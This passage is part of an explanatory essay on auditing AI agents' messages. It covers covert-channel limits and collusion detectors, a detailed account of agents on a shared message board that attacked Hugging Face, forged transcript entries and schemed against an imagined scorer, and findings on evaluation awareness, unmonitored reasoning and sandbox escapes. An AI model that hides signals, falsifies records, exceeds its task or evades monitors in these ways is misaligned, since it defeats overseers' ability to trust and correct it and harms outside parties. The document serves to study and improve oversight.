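messages per group. Here 0.55 is the average rate, 0.10 is the difference, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for those two error rates. If the groups are equally common, such a phrase conveys only about 0.007 bits per message, so 780 runs are enough to expose a very weak signal. As with any sample, the messages should be independent, so each needs its own invented guest.

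The auditor usually won't know which phrase to check. Testing 1,000 phrases, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would produce about 50 false alarms. Dividing the 5% by 1,000 keeps the overall risk of any false alarm at 5%, but the auditor then needs about 1,200 messages per group, which is still feasible for a program that writes its own messages. The signal might also be in a feature the auditor didn't list, such as sentence order or sending time.

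*AgentTell* is itself a test with planted facts, and its precautions would suit an audit of Dana's assistant:

- The researchers rotated the private fact. Agents picked a given option 61.1% of the time when it matched the fact and 1.2% of the time when the user's fact was a different one, so a liking for particular options can't explain the result.
- They ran control sessions in which the agent never visited the first website. Those agents chose the general option 87.2% of the time, compared with 31.2% for agents that had learned the fact.
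- They shuffled the options, so an agent that always clicked the top one wouldn't look as if it were leaking.

To test Dana's assistant in the same way, auditors would swap one illness for another, run some bookings with no medical file, and change the order in which hotels appear. The result would apply only to the version tested and the facts planted, and the assistant might treat invented guests differently if they look artificial. More fundamentally, Pandey and colleagues prove that even a comparison with known facts can reveal nothing if the sender and receiver share a secret key.

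### Restricting the message and the sender

An auditor can also ask the company to leave less room for a hidden signal. Lampson observed that a standard form for bills would limit a program to passing on "a few bits or tens of bits". He also proposed letting the customer calculate the bill from published prices, so that the program could not affect it.

Pandey and colleagues tried this with their incident reports. Trusted software read each message, identified the destination it named, and passed on only a fixed text for that destination or for a rejection. That left 17 possible messages. The receiver made the same decision as before in all 57,344 comparisons, but the program that had previously read the secret every time was now right only 49.95% of the time. They also proved that if the secret is evenly split within each destination, the number of bits the sender can convey per message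 is at most twice its error rate. With 1.4% of reports sent to the wrong destination, the limit is 0.028 bits per message.

This limit holds for every method of hiding, including those that use a shared key. The auditor only has to check the software and count the errors, not detect a signal. But the approach works only if the receiver doesn't need free text, and negotiating a price is hard to do on a form. It also doesn't remove information the task requires. A hotel form needs a box for step-free access, and ticking it still hints at a health problem.

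An agent could use even one spare yes-or-no box on a form to tell the hotel whether Dana gives in. Pandey and colleagues cite *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) for the point that agents may use a small amount of capacity to send the facts that matter most.

Keeping the private fact from the agent that writes to the hotel is safer still. One agent could read Dana's medical file and fill in "step-free: yes", and a second could receive only that entry and write to the hotel. The second agent might still infer why she needs step-free access, but it couldn't pass on a diagnosis it had never received. An auditor could check this separation from access permissions, without interpreting the agent's messages. The note between the two agents would also need a fixed form, or it could carry the diagnosis.

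*AgentTell* gives some support for limiting what an agent carries from one task to the next. Shahriar and colleagues found that agents that had needed a private fact for an earlier task revealed it 71 percentage points more often than agents that had never seen it. The increase was 32 points for agents that had only come across the fact. Agents wrote the fact in their notes in 93% of sessions when the earlier task required it and 26% when it didn't. Once it was in the notes, they revealed it more than 80% of the time either way. The researchers didn't test deleting the fact, and they warn that clearing everything would break tasks that depend on earlier ones.

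### Looking for coordination among many agents

An auditor who can't run the agents has to study what they do in the world. If assistants secretly tell hotels which guests give in, those guests should on average pay more for the same room on the same night. The auditor could compare prices across thousands of bookings without knowing how the hotels found out. But such guests may pay more simply because they give in, even if the assistants tell the hotels nothing.

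Agents for competing suppliers might secretly agree who wins each contract, while every bid looks defensible. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, proposes a detector for such collusion. It combines wording, timing, tool use and the link between messages and the outcome, and sets its alarm threshold using episodes known to be honest. Ghanem assumes that the monitor can't see inside the models but knows the task and sees at least some of the messages. The colluders may know how the detector works, but not which honest episodes set its threshold.

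The paper contains no measured error rates, because Ghanem labels the figures in its results tables as placeholders for experiments still to come. Its firm result is a limit that follows from Cachin's criterion:

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + √(ε/2),

with ε measured using natural logarithms. If ε is 0.005 for each decision and the monitor accepts 1% false alarms, it can catch at most 6% of cases. For independent messages, however, the divergences add up. After 400 messages the total is 2, the square root is 1, and the formula no longer rules out catching every case. A patient auditor may therefore find a signal that is invisible in any one message, unless the divergence is exactly zero.

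*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) measured error rates in simulated committees of three to eight agents. Some of the agents had secret instructions to push for the wrong option, and usually a private channel for planning it. In 57% of attempts, none of these agents argued for that option in public before the vote. The best monitor of the members' public positions caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. The monitor never received the messages in which the planning took place, so these results aren't evidence of clever hiding. An audit that included the private channel would have had much more evidence.

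Probes on the agents' activations had seemed far better, with nearly perfect scores in earlier work. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction to collude but refused. A published probe couldn't distinguish them from the colluders, and another published method flagged 85% of the refusers and 88% of the colluders. Both methods had mostly detected the instruction rather than the decision to collude. A probe trained on agents' own choices detected the decision, but caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate also didn't stay at 1% when the researchers reworded the prompts, so an auditor can't set a threshold on one company's agents and trust it on another's.

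Statistical tests can also find coordination that isn't there. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) analysed logs from a small German wiki that thousands of agents had used as a message board in mid-2026. It tested whether pairs of edits made to the same page at about the same time came from different agents more often than chance would predict. The result was highly significant (p ≈ 0.0005), but the software had already discarded every pair made by a single agent. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs therefore came from different agents, which made a significant result almost certain. The corrected test showed individual agents editing in bursts, but no coordination between different agents.

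Yet the agents had coordinated by relaying answers to each other in posts that anyone could read. A search for words such as "message" and "reply" found 33 of these posts, while a search for words the agents actually used, such as "relay" and "cohort", found 4,320. An auditor who relied only on the corrected test would have missed them all, so it makes sense to read some of the messages before testing for hidden patterns.

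### From "undetectable in theory" to "unauditable in practice"

If agents can hide information perfectly, it may seem that nobody can audit them. That conclusion needs four premises, and they aren't equally good.

1. A sender can hide information so well that nobody who sees only the messages can detect it. This is true, and the example with two questions about price is enough to show it. But it requires an exact match over whole conversations, or cryptography. With anything less, evidence builds up as messages accumulate.
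2. The agents that people use will hide information that well. None of these studies shows it. The agents in *AgentTell* left a clear record of every revealing click, and Pandey and colleagues built their matching sender on purpose. An auditor can't assume the opposite either, because a perfectly hidden signal would leave no trace in the message logs that researchers usually have.
3. An auditor can only watch. This is false when the auditor can run the assistant on invented guests or have its maker change the message format. It is true of old logs, and often of another company's agents.
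4. An audit has to find the hidden message. This is false. If the agent that wrote to the hotel had no access to Dana's diagnosis, or could only fill in a form, the auditor can limit what it revealed without decoding anything.

The argument does hold for an auditor who has only an old log of free-text messages between two companies' agents and can't run either agent. That auditor could still prove that an agent had openly disclosed something, but couldn't certify that the ordinary-looking messages carried no hidden information. The assistant's maker is in a much better position, because it can test the current version with planted facts and decide what information the next version can access.

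## What it took to read 70,000 agent messages after the Hugging Face attack

In the summer of 2026, outside investigators had to interpret an old log of agents' messages after a security test at OpenAI went wrong. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and how much they trust it. They couldn't question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. But a single company had run all the agents and kept records of most of their actions and reasoning, so the investigators had far more evidence than anyone auditing Dana's hotel booking would.

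### The incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets software with a known flaw and has to use the flaw to retrieve data called the flag. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

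From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sealed environment. But they all fetched software from the same internal server, where they could create folders and see each other's. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task put a request for help in a folder's name. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents a week later and disclosed this on 21 July.

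OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the first message on an earlier board to 12 May. An internal team noticed this kind of activity in late May. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced it to agents using an improvised message board, and advised that the test could continue. OpenAI could have read the messages at any point in those weeks, but the people who knew about them didn't recognise their importance.

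### Three people and six days

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits, and had:

- about 1.2 million entries from the message board
- about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers
- about $400,000 worth of free model usage, mostly of GPT-5.6 Sol, to do the reading.

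The investigators could hardly have read the transcripts without AI. Many ran to millions of tokens. A million tokens of English is roughly 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even at only a million tokens each, all 1,300 transcripts would have taken one person 65,000 hours, or more than thirty working years. OpenAI raised the investigators' limit on model usage from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last.

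### Sorting, decoding and tracing

Most of the sorting relied on labels and required no understanding of the messages. The agents began nearly every post with "zz", which put it at the top of the server's listing, and then usually added a label such as ASK, RESULT or HOLD. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to write simple text patterns that recognised these labels.

| Kind of entry | Number |
|---|---|
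| Information and ideas | 37,597 |
| Questions and requests | 19,327 |
| Results | 6,753 |
| Coordination, such as "hold" or "stop" | 3,854 |
| Automated logs | 3,146 |
| Files | 5,855, in 1,048,169 fragments |
| Not sorted | 81,751 |

These categories show how the agents labeled their messages, which is less informative than knowing what the messages conveyed. The table also contains about 70,700 messages that aren't files, while the report's text gives about 63,000, which seems to leave out the coordination messages and automated logs. Most of the unsorted entries are probably file fragments, but the investigators think a few thousand are messages.

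Files made up most of the traffic because agents had to split each one across hundreds or thousands of entries. The investigators reassembled and decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 files, or 77%. The rest were incomplete or corrupted. Most of the decoded files were compressed archives, and the investigators ran or inspected only a small share of them, so they can't confirm what the others contain.

To check whether they had the right transcripts, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search for who wrote each one. It found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely or certain author for another six, but couldn't trace the last one. They conclude that the agents in their transcripts wrote "well over 95%" of the messages. With one miss in 100, the 95% upper bound on the missing share is about 4.7%, so "over 95%" is justified but "well over" is a little generous.

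An earlier version of this check had led OpenAI to provide a broader set of transcripts. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. In these, the investigators could find who wrote only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and found who wrote a quarter of them. It then provided about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Some of these were already in the earlier set. Without the check, the investigators would have published an account based on a minority of the activity.

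### A message in English that needed translating

The board's first request for help read:

"zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA"

PHASEONE stands for the program the agent had to hack, and ARV010841 for the flaw it had to use. The agent wrote "no consumer" because it had worked out that the flaw affected only data that no other part of the program used, so the flaw couldn't lead it to the flag. An auditor who knew every English word in the message would still need to know the agent's task and something about software to understand it.

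The agent then named itself PHASEONE10841, and a later agent with the same task took a similar name. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of a large project. They did not learn it was a name until their third visit.

Other agents often understood such messages immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents already shared the missing context because they had the same or similar models and tasks. This is jargon tied to shared context, like "She's another Rotterdam", except that the agents hadn't needed an earlier conversation to share it. Investigators could recover the context from the transcripts, but not from the board alone.

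### What the agents wrote about their judge

Within hours, the agents found a way to calculate the correct flag for any task without hacking the target. They could have submitted these flags and passed, but they held back because some of them had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether the agent obtained the flag through the intended flaw. They concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated.

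The agents coined terms based on this belief. They called the scorer "causal" because it supposedly checked what had caused an agent to have the flag. The board's founder described it as "STRICT_CAUSAL" when handing its notes to a successor. The agents called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen the calculated flag, because the scorer would supposedly find the flag early in the transcript and disqualify that agent, however convincing its later work looked.

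These terms affected how agents treated each other. Some warned newcomers not to look at the flag. Others needed volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteer's own task, and argued that a poisoned agent had nothing left to lose. The successor handed out hundreds of assignments, most aimed at getting past the imagined check. Agents tried to replace the target program with an easier one, alter their own records, and interfere with the scoring.

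This work led to the attack on Hugging Face, because agents hoped to find details of the scorer there. An AI analyst read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer. The investigators didn't have time to check these verdicts in detail.

The agents' belief was false. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained the flag, so the agents' work on the supposed check didn't raise their score. OpenAI calls the episode a "failed metagame", meaning that the agents reasoned about how the test would be marked and got it wrong.

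An auditor couldn't have discovered the mistake from the messages, which described a nonexistent scorer fairly consistently. The investigators learned the truth from OpenAI. An agent's remark about an overseer, like a remark about Dana, shows at most what the agent believed, and checking whether that belief was true requires information about the overseer.

That overseer was a program, and the agents had no human user. The investigators report nothing resembling "She gives in if you wait". Whenever they saw an agent explain why it wanted to alter its transcript, its aim was to fool the automated scorer. They searched separately for attempts to deceive people and found only a few weak cases, such as a harmless-sounding description attached to a malicious change in Hugging Face's code. The incident is good evidence that agents will discuss an automated overseer and plan around it, but it shows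 very little about what they would say about a person they work for.

One exchange did concern a real person. It involved two agents using a computer that agents had broken into. One proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, described the idea as possible social engineering, and asked the other agents to consent or veto. The second agent vetoed it, and the first complied.

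### Agents that thought of alerting someone

Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript for agents that considered warning people about what other agents were doing. It returned ten cases, of which between three and six were genuine. None of those agents warned a person or looked for a way to reach one. One decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Another wondered whether it could notify somebody and concluded, "No user." Some raised the matter on the message board instead, including one that called for urgent containment after it saw a private key in some logs.

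OpenAI quotes agents that found the board, called the attack unethical and declined to help. But OpenAI's staff would have learned nothing from a refusal unless they happened to read that agent's transcript.

### Missing channels

The investigators came closer to having enough messages than to meeting any other condition for an audit. They had nearly all the messages on the board, so sampling error hardly affected their main findings. They had more trouble getting a complete record, because the agents kept finding new places to write.

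Another board had started about five hours before the main one, using a different feature of the same server. Agents also wrote in other parts of the server, and exchanged files through outside services and through Hugging Face itself. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the agents' messages on that server during the period. Wijk and colleagues found this plausible but didn't check it carefully, and the estimate doesn't cover the outside services. They searched the transcripts for other channels but missed one, which they later found while looking for attempts to delete messages.

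The transcripts had gaps too. Some stopped early, and agents' environments sometimes reset, which wiped recent activity from the record. The investigators think they had records of a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the board between 7 and 13 July.

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover the boards that agents used in May or the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. Almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI had replaced the server on 6 July, which cleared the board then in use. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the replacement.

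### Records that the agents had changed

Agents deliberately put false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. These entries show a different command from the one that ran, or output that the command never produced. In one test, a command that should have returned "REAL" appears to have returned "SPOOFTEST".

All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests like this one. This is only partly reassuring, because a subtle forgery would be harder to find. Their search also missed some cases they already knew about, including one by the agent that founded the board. They argue that agents capable of leaving no trace would probably have left some half-successful attempts earlier, and the investigators saw none. This argument is reasonable for the period they studied, but it depends on AI analysts recognising such attempts.

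The messages seem to be in better condition. Agents sometimes tried to edit or delete posts, but the investigators never saw an attempt succeed. However, OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the systems it ran on. The investigators had no transcripts from that later break-in, so they couldn't check whether agents had used their new access to change the board. A copy taken on 13 July, or a digest of each entry, could have settled the question.

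### AI analysts reading AI agents

GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. It ran twelve searches, which the investigators call sweeps. In each one, it went through every transcript looking for one kind of behaviour, explained each example it found and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the highest-rated examples and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up their conclusions. Their write-ups ran to well over a thousand pages, which the three investigators could only spot-check. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that one researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation".

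Some mistakes took the investigators a while to notice. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues expect that other mistakes remain in the published report.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face and described this as routine diagnostics. The analyst's summary didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from the board, which consisted of the other agents in the attack.

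Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the analyst made this worse, because it had taken part in the incident and was reviewing the actions of its own copies. The investigators didn't notice it lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. An auditor could have another developer's model read a random sample of the same transcripts, then compare the two models' conclusions. The second model wouldn't be reviewing its own copies, though the two might still share some blind spots.

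How far the analysts can be trusted depends on whether someone could check the result. The transcripts didn't record when individual actions happened, so the investigators had AI agents estimate the times from clues such as a clock reading in a command's output. To test this method, the investigators hid times they already knew and compared them with the agents' estimates. The typical error in about 139,000 tests was 12 seconds, but the test worked best where clues were plentiful, and one estimate was about nine hours out. The investigators had no known answers against which to check the searches for behaviour. One classifier found that at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in altering their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

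A sweep that finds nothing is even weaker evidence. An early sweep for deception missed the false entries in the transcripts, and the investigators added a search for them only after noticing examples during their third visit. Like a probe, a sweep detects only what someone thought to look for. The count of three to six agents that considered alerting people may also be too low, because Wijk and colleagues don't estimate how many such cases the sweep missed. They could have estimated this by planting invented examples in the transcripts and checking how many the sweep found.

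They think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but that nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available. People could still have read a small random sample of the transcripts in which the analysts found nothing.

### What OpenAI controlled

METR and Redwood Research took no payment, though they used the models for free. OpenAI chose the period and agreed with them on the seven questions they would answer. The investigators could ask for more data but couldn't fetch it themselves. In practice OpenAI was generous, since it invited them back twice and gave them transcripts that weakened its own first selection.

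OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, down from over 100 in the private version, so many of the "quotations" are paraphrases. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because readers know that the people who saw the missing material don't think it would change the findings.

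The investigators calculated that resets had wiped 7.5% of the agents' activity after the agents joined the board, then decided that this was too high and settled on 3% to 4%. OpenAI removed their reasons, so readers can't check the reasoning behind the lower figure, which bears directly on how complete the record was.

Wijk and colleagues say they didn't want to discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgment calls about drafting and redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. An official investigator with legal powers wouldn't have to worry about being invited back.

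### Where OpenAI's account differs

OpenAI published its own report on the same day as the outside one. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the outside one is 91. The reports agree on the main events and on how rarely agents tried to deceive people, but they differ on two points that matter for an audit.

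The two reports seem to disagree about whether the agents managed to falsify records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but the investigators found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. They could both be right if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record. Neither report explains this, though the investigators guessed that a scorer checking for cheating would have read transcripts like theirs. OpenAI had read the investigators' draft before publishing its own report. Until someone identifies which logs OpenAI meant, an auditor should assume transcripts of this kind can contain forgeries.

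OpenAI and the investigators also disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. The investigators' AI analyst judged that about 60% of the 100 agents mainly wanted to learn about the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. These explanations overlap, because another agent's transcript could help with either goal and OpenAI also describes the belief about the scorer as a reason the agents kept going. Still, the investigators' explanation fits better with the fact that the agents already had the flags.

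### What the reasoning added

By the second visit, the investigators had the whole board but only a minority of the relevant transcripts, which gives some idea of what the messages could show alone. They could sort the messages and see conventions developing, but they remained very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. Once they had nearly all the transcripts, they could tell who had written a message, who had read it and what the reader did next. That let them assign messages to projects and put the projects in order. Some of these findings came from the agents' recorded actions rather than their reasoning.

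The agents' reasoning was most useful for learning their motives and what they never posted. The investigators searched the transcripts, not the board, to find the few agents that had considered alerting people. Many others wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but carried on. One did so because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same ("peers doing it"). An auditor who read only the board might have concluded that most agents didn't realise they were doing anything wrong.

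Reading the reasoning sooner might also have prevented the attack. OpenAI already had programs that monitor models' reasoning, but hadn't run them on these tests. OpenAI later ran its current monitor on the records and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This result probably overstates how well the monitor would have worked at the time, because OpenAI had improved it since and was testing it on a known incident.

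The reasoning was so informative partly because the agents made no effort to disguise it. They worked hard to alter the record of their actions, but a search for attempts to manipulate their written reasoning found none. They seem to have assumed that the scorer wouldn't read it. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest the reason may be that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning. If the agents had believed that the imaginary scorer read their reasoning too, the investigators might have learned much less from it.

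## Shared theories of users and overseers

A shared theory is a belief about a user or overseer that several agents hold and act on. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face acted on the same false belief about a scorer. If a dozen hotels' agents all believed that Dana gives in when they wait, and held their prices whenever her assistant wrote to them, that belief would be a shared theory. Each hotel's log might look reasonable on its own, and an auditor would have to compare all twelve to see why Dana pays more wherever she goes.

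### Three grades of shared belief

Agents can share a belief to different degrees. Suppose each of a company's 100 agents has noticed that the company's reviewer has time to investigate only ten alarms a day.

- Parallel belief: each agent believes this but has no idea what the others believe.
- Recognised agreement: each agent also knows that the others believe it.
- Common knowledge: each agent knows that the others know, knows that they know that it knows, and so on without end.

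The grades of shared knowledge matter when acting on a belief benefits an agent only if others act too. An agent that breaks a rule alone and sets off an alarm will get the reviewer's full attention. If all 100 agents do so on the same day, each has only a 10% chance of getting it. An agent that knows about the limit on the reviewer's attention but nothing about the other agents has no reason to try. Knowing that the others have noticed the limit isn't enough either, because they may hold back if they don't realise that this agent has noticed it too. Common knowledge removes that doubt, although the agents still need some reason to expect each other to act.

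Agents can have common knowledge without thinking through an endless series of "I know that you know". A post on a board that they all read, with replies from many of them, has much the same effect as an announcement in a crowded room. The agents on the Hugging Face board probably came close to common knowledge with their theory about the scorer, although "common belief" is the better term because the theory was false.

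Dana could lose money from parallel belief alone, because a hotel's agent that thinks she gives in has a reason not to lower its price, whatever the other hotels' agents think.

### When a single agent suspects a test

A shared theory differs from theory of mind, which is a single agent's ability to track others' beliefs. Agents can hold the same belief without this ability, but they need it to recognise that they agree, and they don't always have it. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), agents played a guessing game in groups of ten. Some worked out that the other players might be changing their guesses but got no further. One wrote, "Perhaps the other players guess is changing. But no information."

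An agent can also suspect that it is being tested, even when no other agents are involved. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published findings on such suspicion and on monitoring more generally. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) explains that developers often use one AI agent to monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning text. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

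The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) states that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought, and that OpenAI found in its own tests that agents write much less reasoning after learning they are being monitored.

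AISI also measured how much models can do without writing anything a monitor could read. GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models could only solve problems this way that would take such a student up to about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving out of their reasoning content they are told to omit, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

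In another experiment, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. With the weakest protections, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all its runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

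A model may consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is or changing its behaviour. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects, in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, that Anthropic says little or nothing about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

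In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat and tested the effect of adding a single line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. An auditor also can't rely on reasoning text to detect awareness of being tested. Interpretability tools showed a Mythos model recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without any trace of this in its written reasoning, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*.

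### Agreement without messages

Each run in AISI's test started a fresh copy of the model, so the 96% figure means nearly every copy raised the same question. Copies of a model have the same weights and tend to draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. If 1,000 copies of a customer-service agent each read the instruction "Complaints go to the review team", many of them may conclude, without communicating with each other, that nobody reads the chats without complaints.

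A false belief about people kept recurring in this way in AISI's own cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then put the model through simulated versions of the test. It frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. Models from other companies behaved similarly. This belief was about bystanders, but a belief about a reviewer could in principle recur in the same way.

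Economists have long studied how people coordinate without talking. Two strangers who win a prize for naming the same number between 1 and 100 often pick 1, 50 or 100, because those numbers stand out. Such choices are called focal points. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer:

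agreement = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where n is the number of players and mⱼ is the number who chose option j. They then multiplied this by the number of options, so that random choice scores about 1.

When asked to coordinate on the Amsterdam questions, people scored 1.85, Qwen models 1.92 and Llama models 2.24. Models from the same family agreed more than models from different families. On the Nottingham questions, people clearly beat a mixed group of models. Letting the models reason for longer didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then picked the first option, which was useless because the researchers had shuffled the options.

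Models sometimes agree for reasons that wouldn't occur to most people. Offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, most people guessed that others would choose 2000. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list. Agreement on the Nottingham questions was 0.87 points lower when people's answers were mixed with GPT-oss-120B's than among people alone. An auditor therefore can't rely on what seems obvious to a person to predict what copies of a model will conclude about a reviewer.

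*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether copies of the same model can coordinate without sending messages. Each copy played a single round, knowing only the rules and that the other players ran the same model. A score of 0 meant the result that game theory predicts for players with no way to coordinate, and 1 meant the best joint result. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four.

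The copies did well when they had to make the same choice. When they had to make different choices, several of the smaller open models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result, because both copies reasoned to the same option. In teams with three options each, nearly all the models did worse than the game-theory baseline in nearly every type of game. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of the team games because of the cost, so those models may not fail in larger groups.

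Copies of a model could therefore quite easily arrive at the same belief about a reviewer and respond in the same way. Without communicating, they would find it much harder to arrange a plan in which one agent distracts the reviewer while another breaks a rule. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* similarly suggests that how reliably independent agents coordinate depends on shared artefacts, repeated interaction and common knowledge. But the experiments all used games with a short list of options, whereas a theory about a reviewer could take any form.

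### What a message audit would find

Suppose an auditor has every message that 1,000 customer-service agents sent each other, unaltered and in plain English, and none mentions their reviewer. The auditor correctly concludes that the agents told each other nothing about the reviewer. Yet nearly all of them may be talking customers out of complaining because they share a theory about how the reviewer judges them. Their messages to each other would be the same whether or not they held this theory, so reading the messages can't reveal it.

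The auditor would learn more by running the agents. One test is to start 100 separate copies, give them the same instructions, and ask which chats the reviewer opens, with five possible answers. Suppose 80 copies choose "chats with complaints" and five choose each of the other answers. The agreement is then

(80 × 79 + 4 × 5 × 4) / (100 × 99) ≈ 0.65,

where random choice would give 0.2. The auditor can then delete the line about complaints from the instructions and see whether the copies still agree. If they don't, that line was probably the source.

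Agents' answers to questions can mislead, though. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The auditor should therefore also check what the agents do, for example by having invented customers hint at a complaint and counting how often the agents discourage it. All of this requires access to the model and its instructions, but not a message log.

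### How a false claim gains support

Theories that spread by message give an auditor much more to read. "The ledger remembers" spread through agents' conversations in Emergence World. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a deliberate test of how false claims spread. The researchers staged attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents ran on several OpenAI models and could post on a forum, send private messages, trade, and vote on each other's posts. They had been active for weeks and had built up reputations.

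In one attack, the researchers manipulated an agent into posting a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Other agents invented supporting details. One agent called the discussion "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes. Votes and comments made the claim more visible, which attracted more comments, and agents took the growing discussion as evidence.

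An auditor with the forum's full record could count 42 agents, but none of them was an independent witness, because the claim was made up. To establish this, the auditor would have to check what each agent had read before it commented. Microsoft Research recommends that platforms keep clear records of which agents communicated what to whom. Even so, nothing in the activity linked the post to the attacker.

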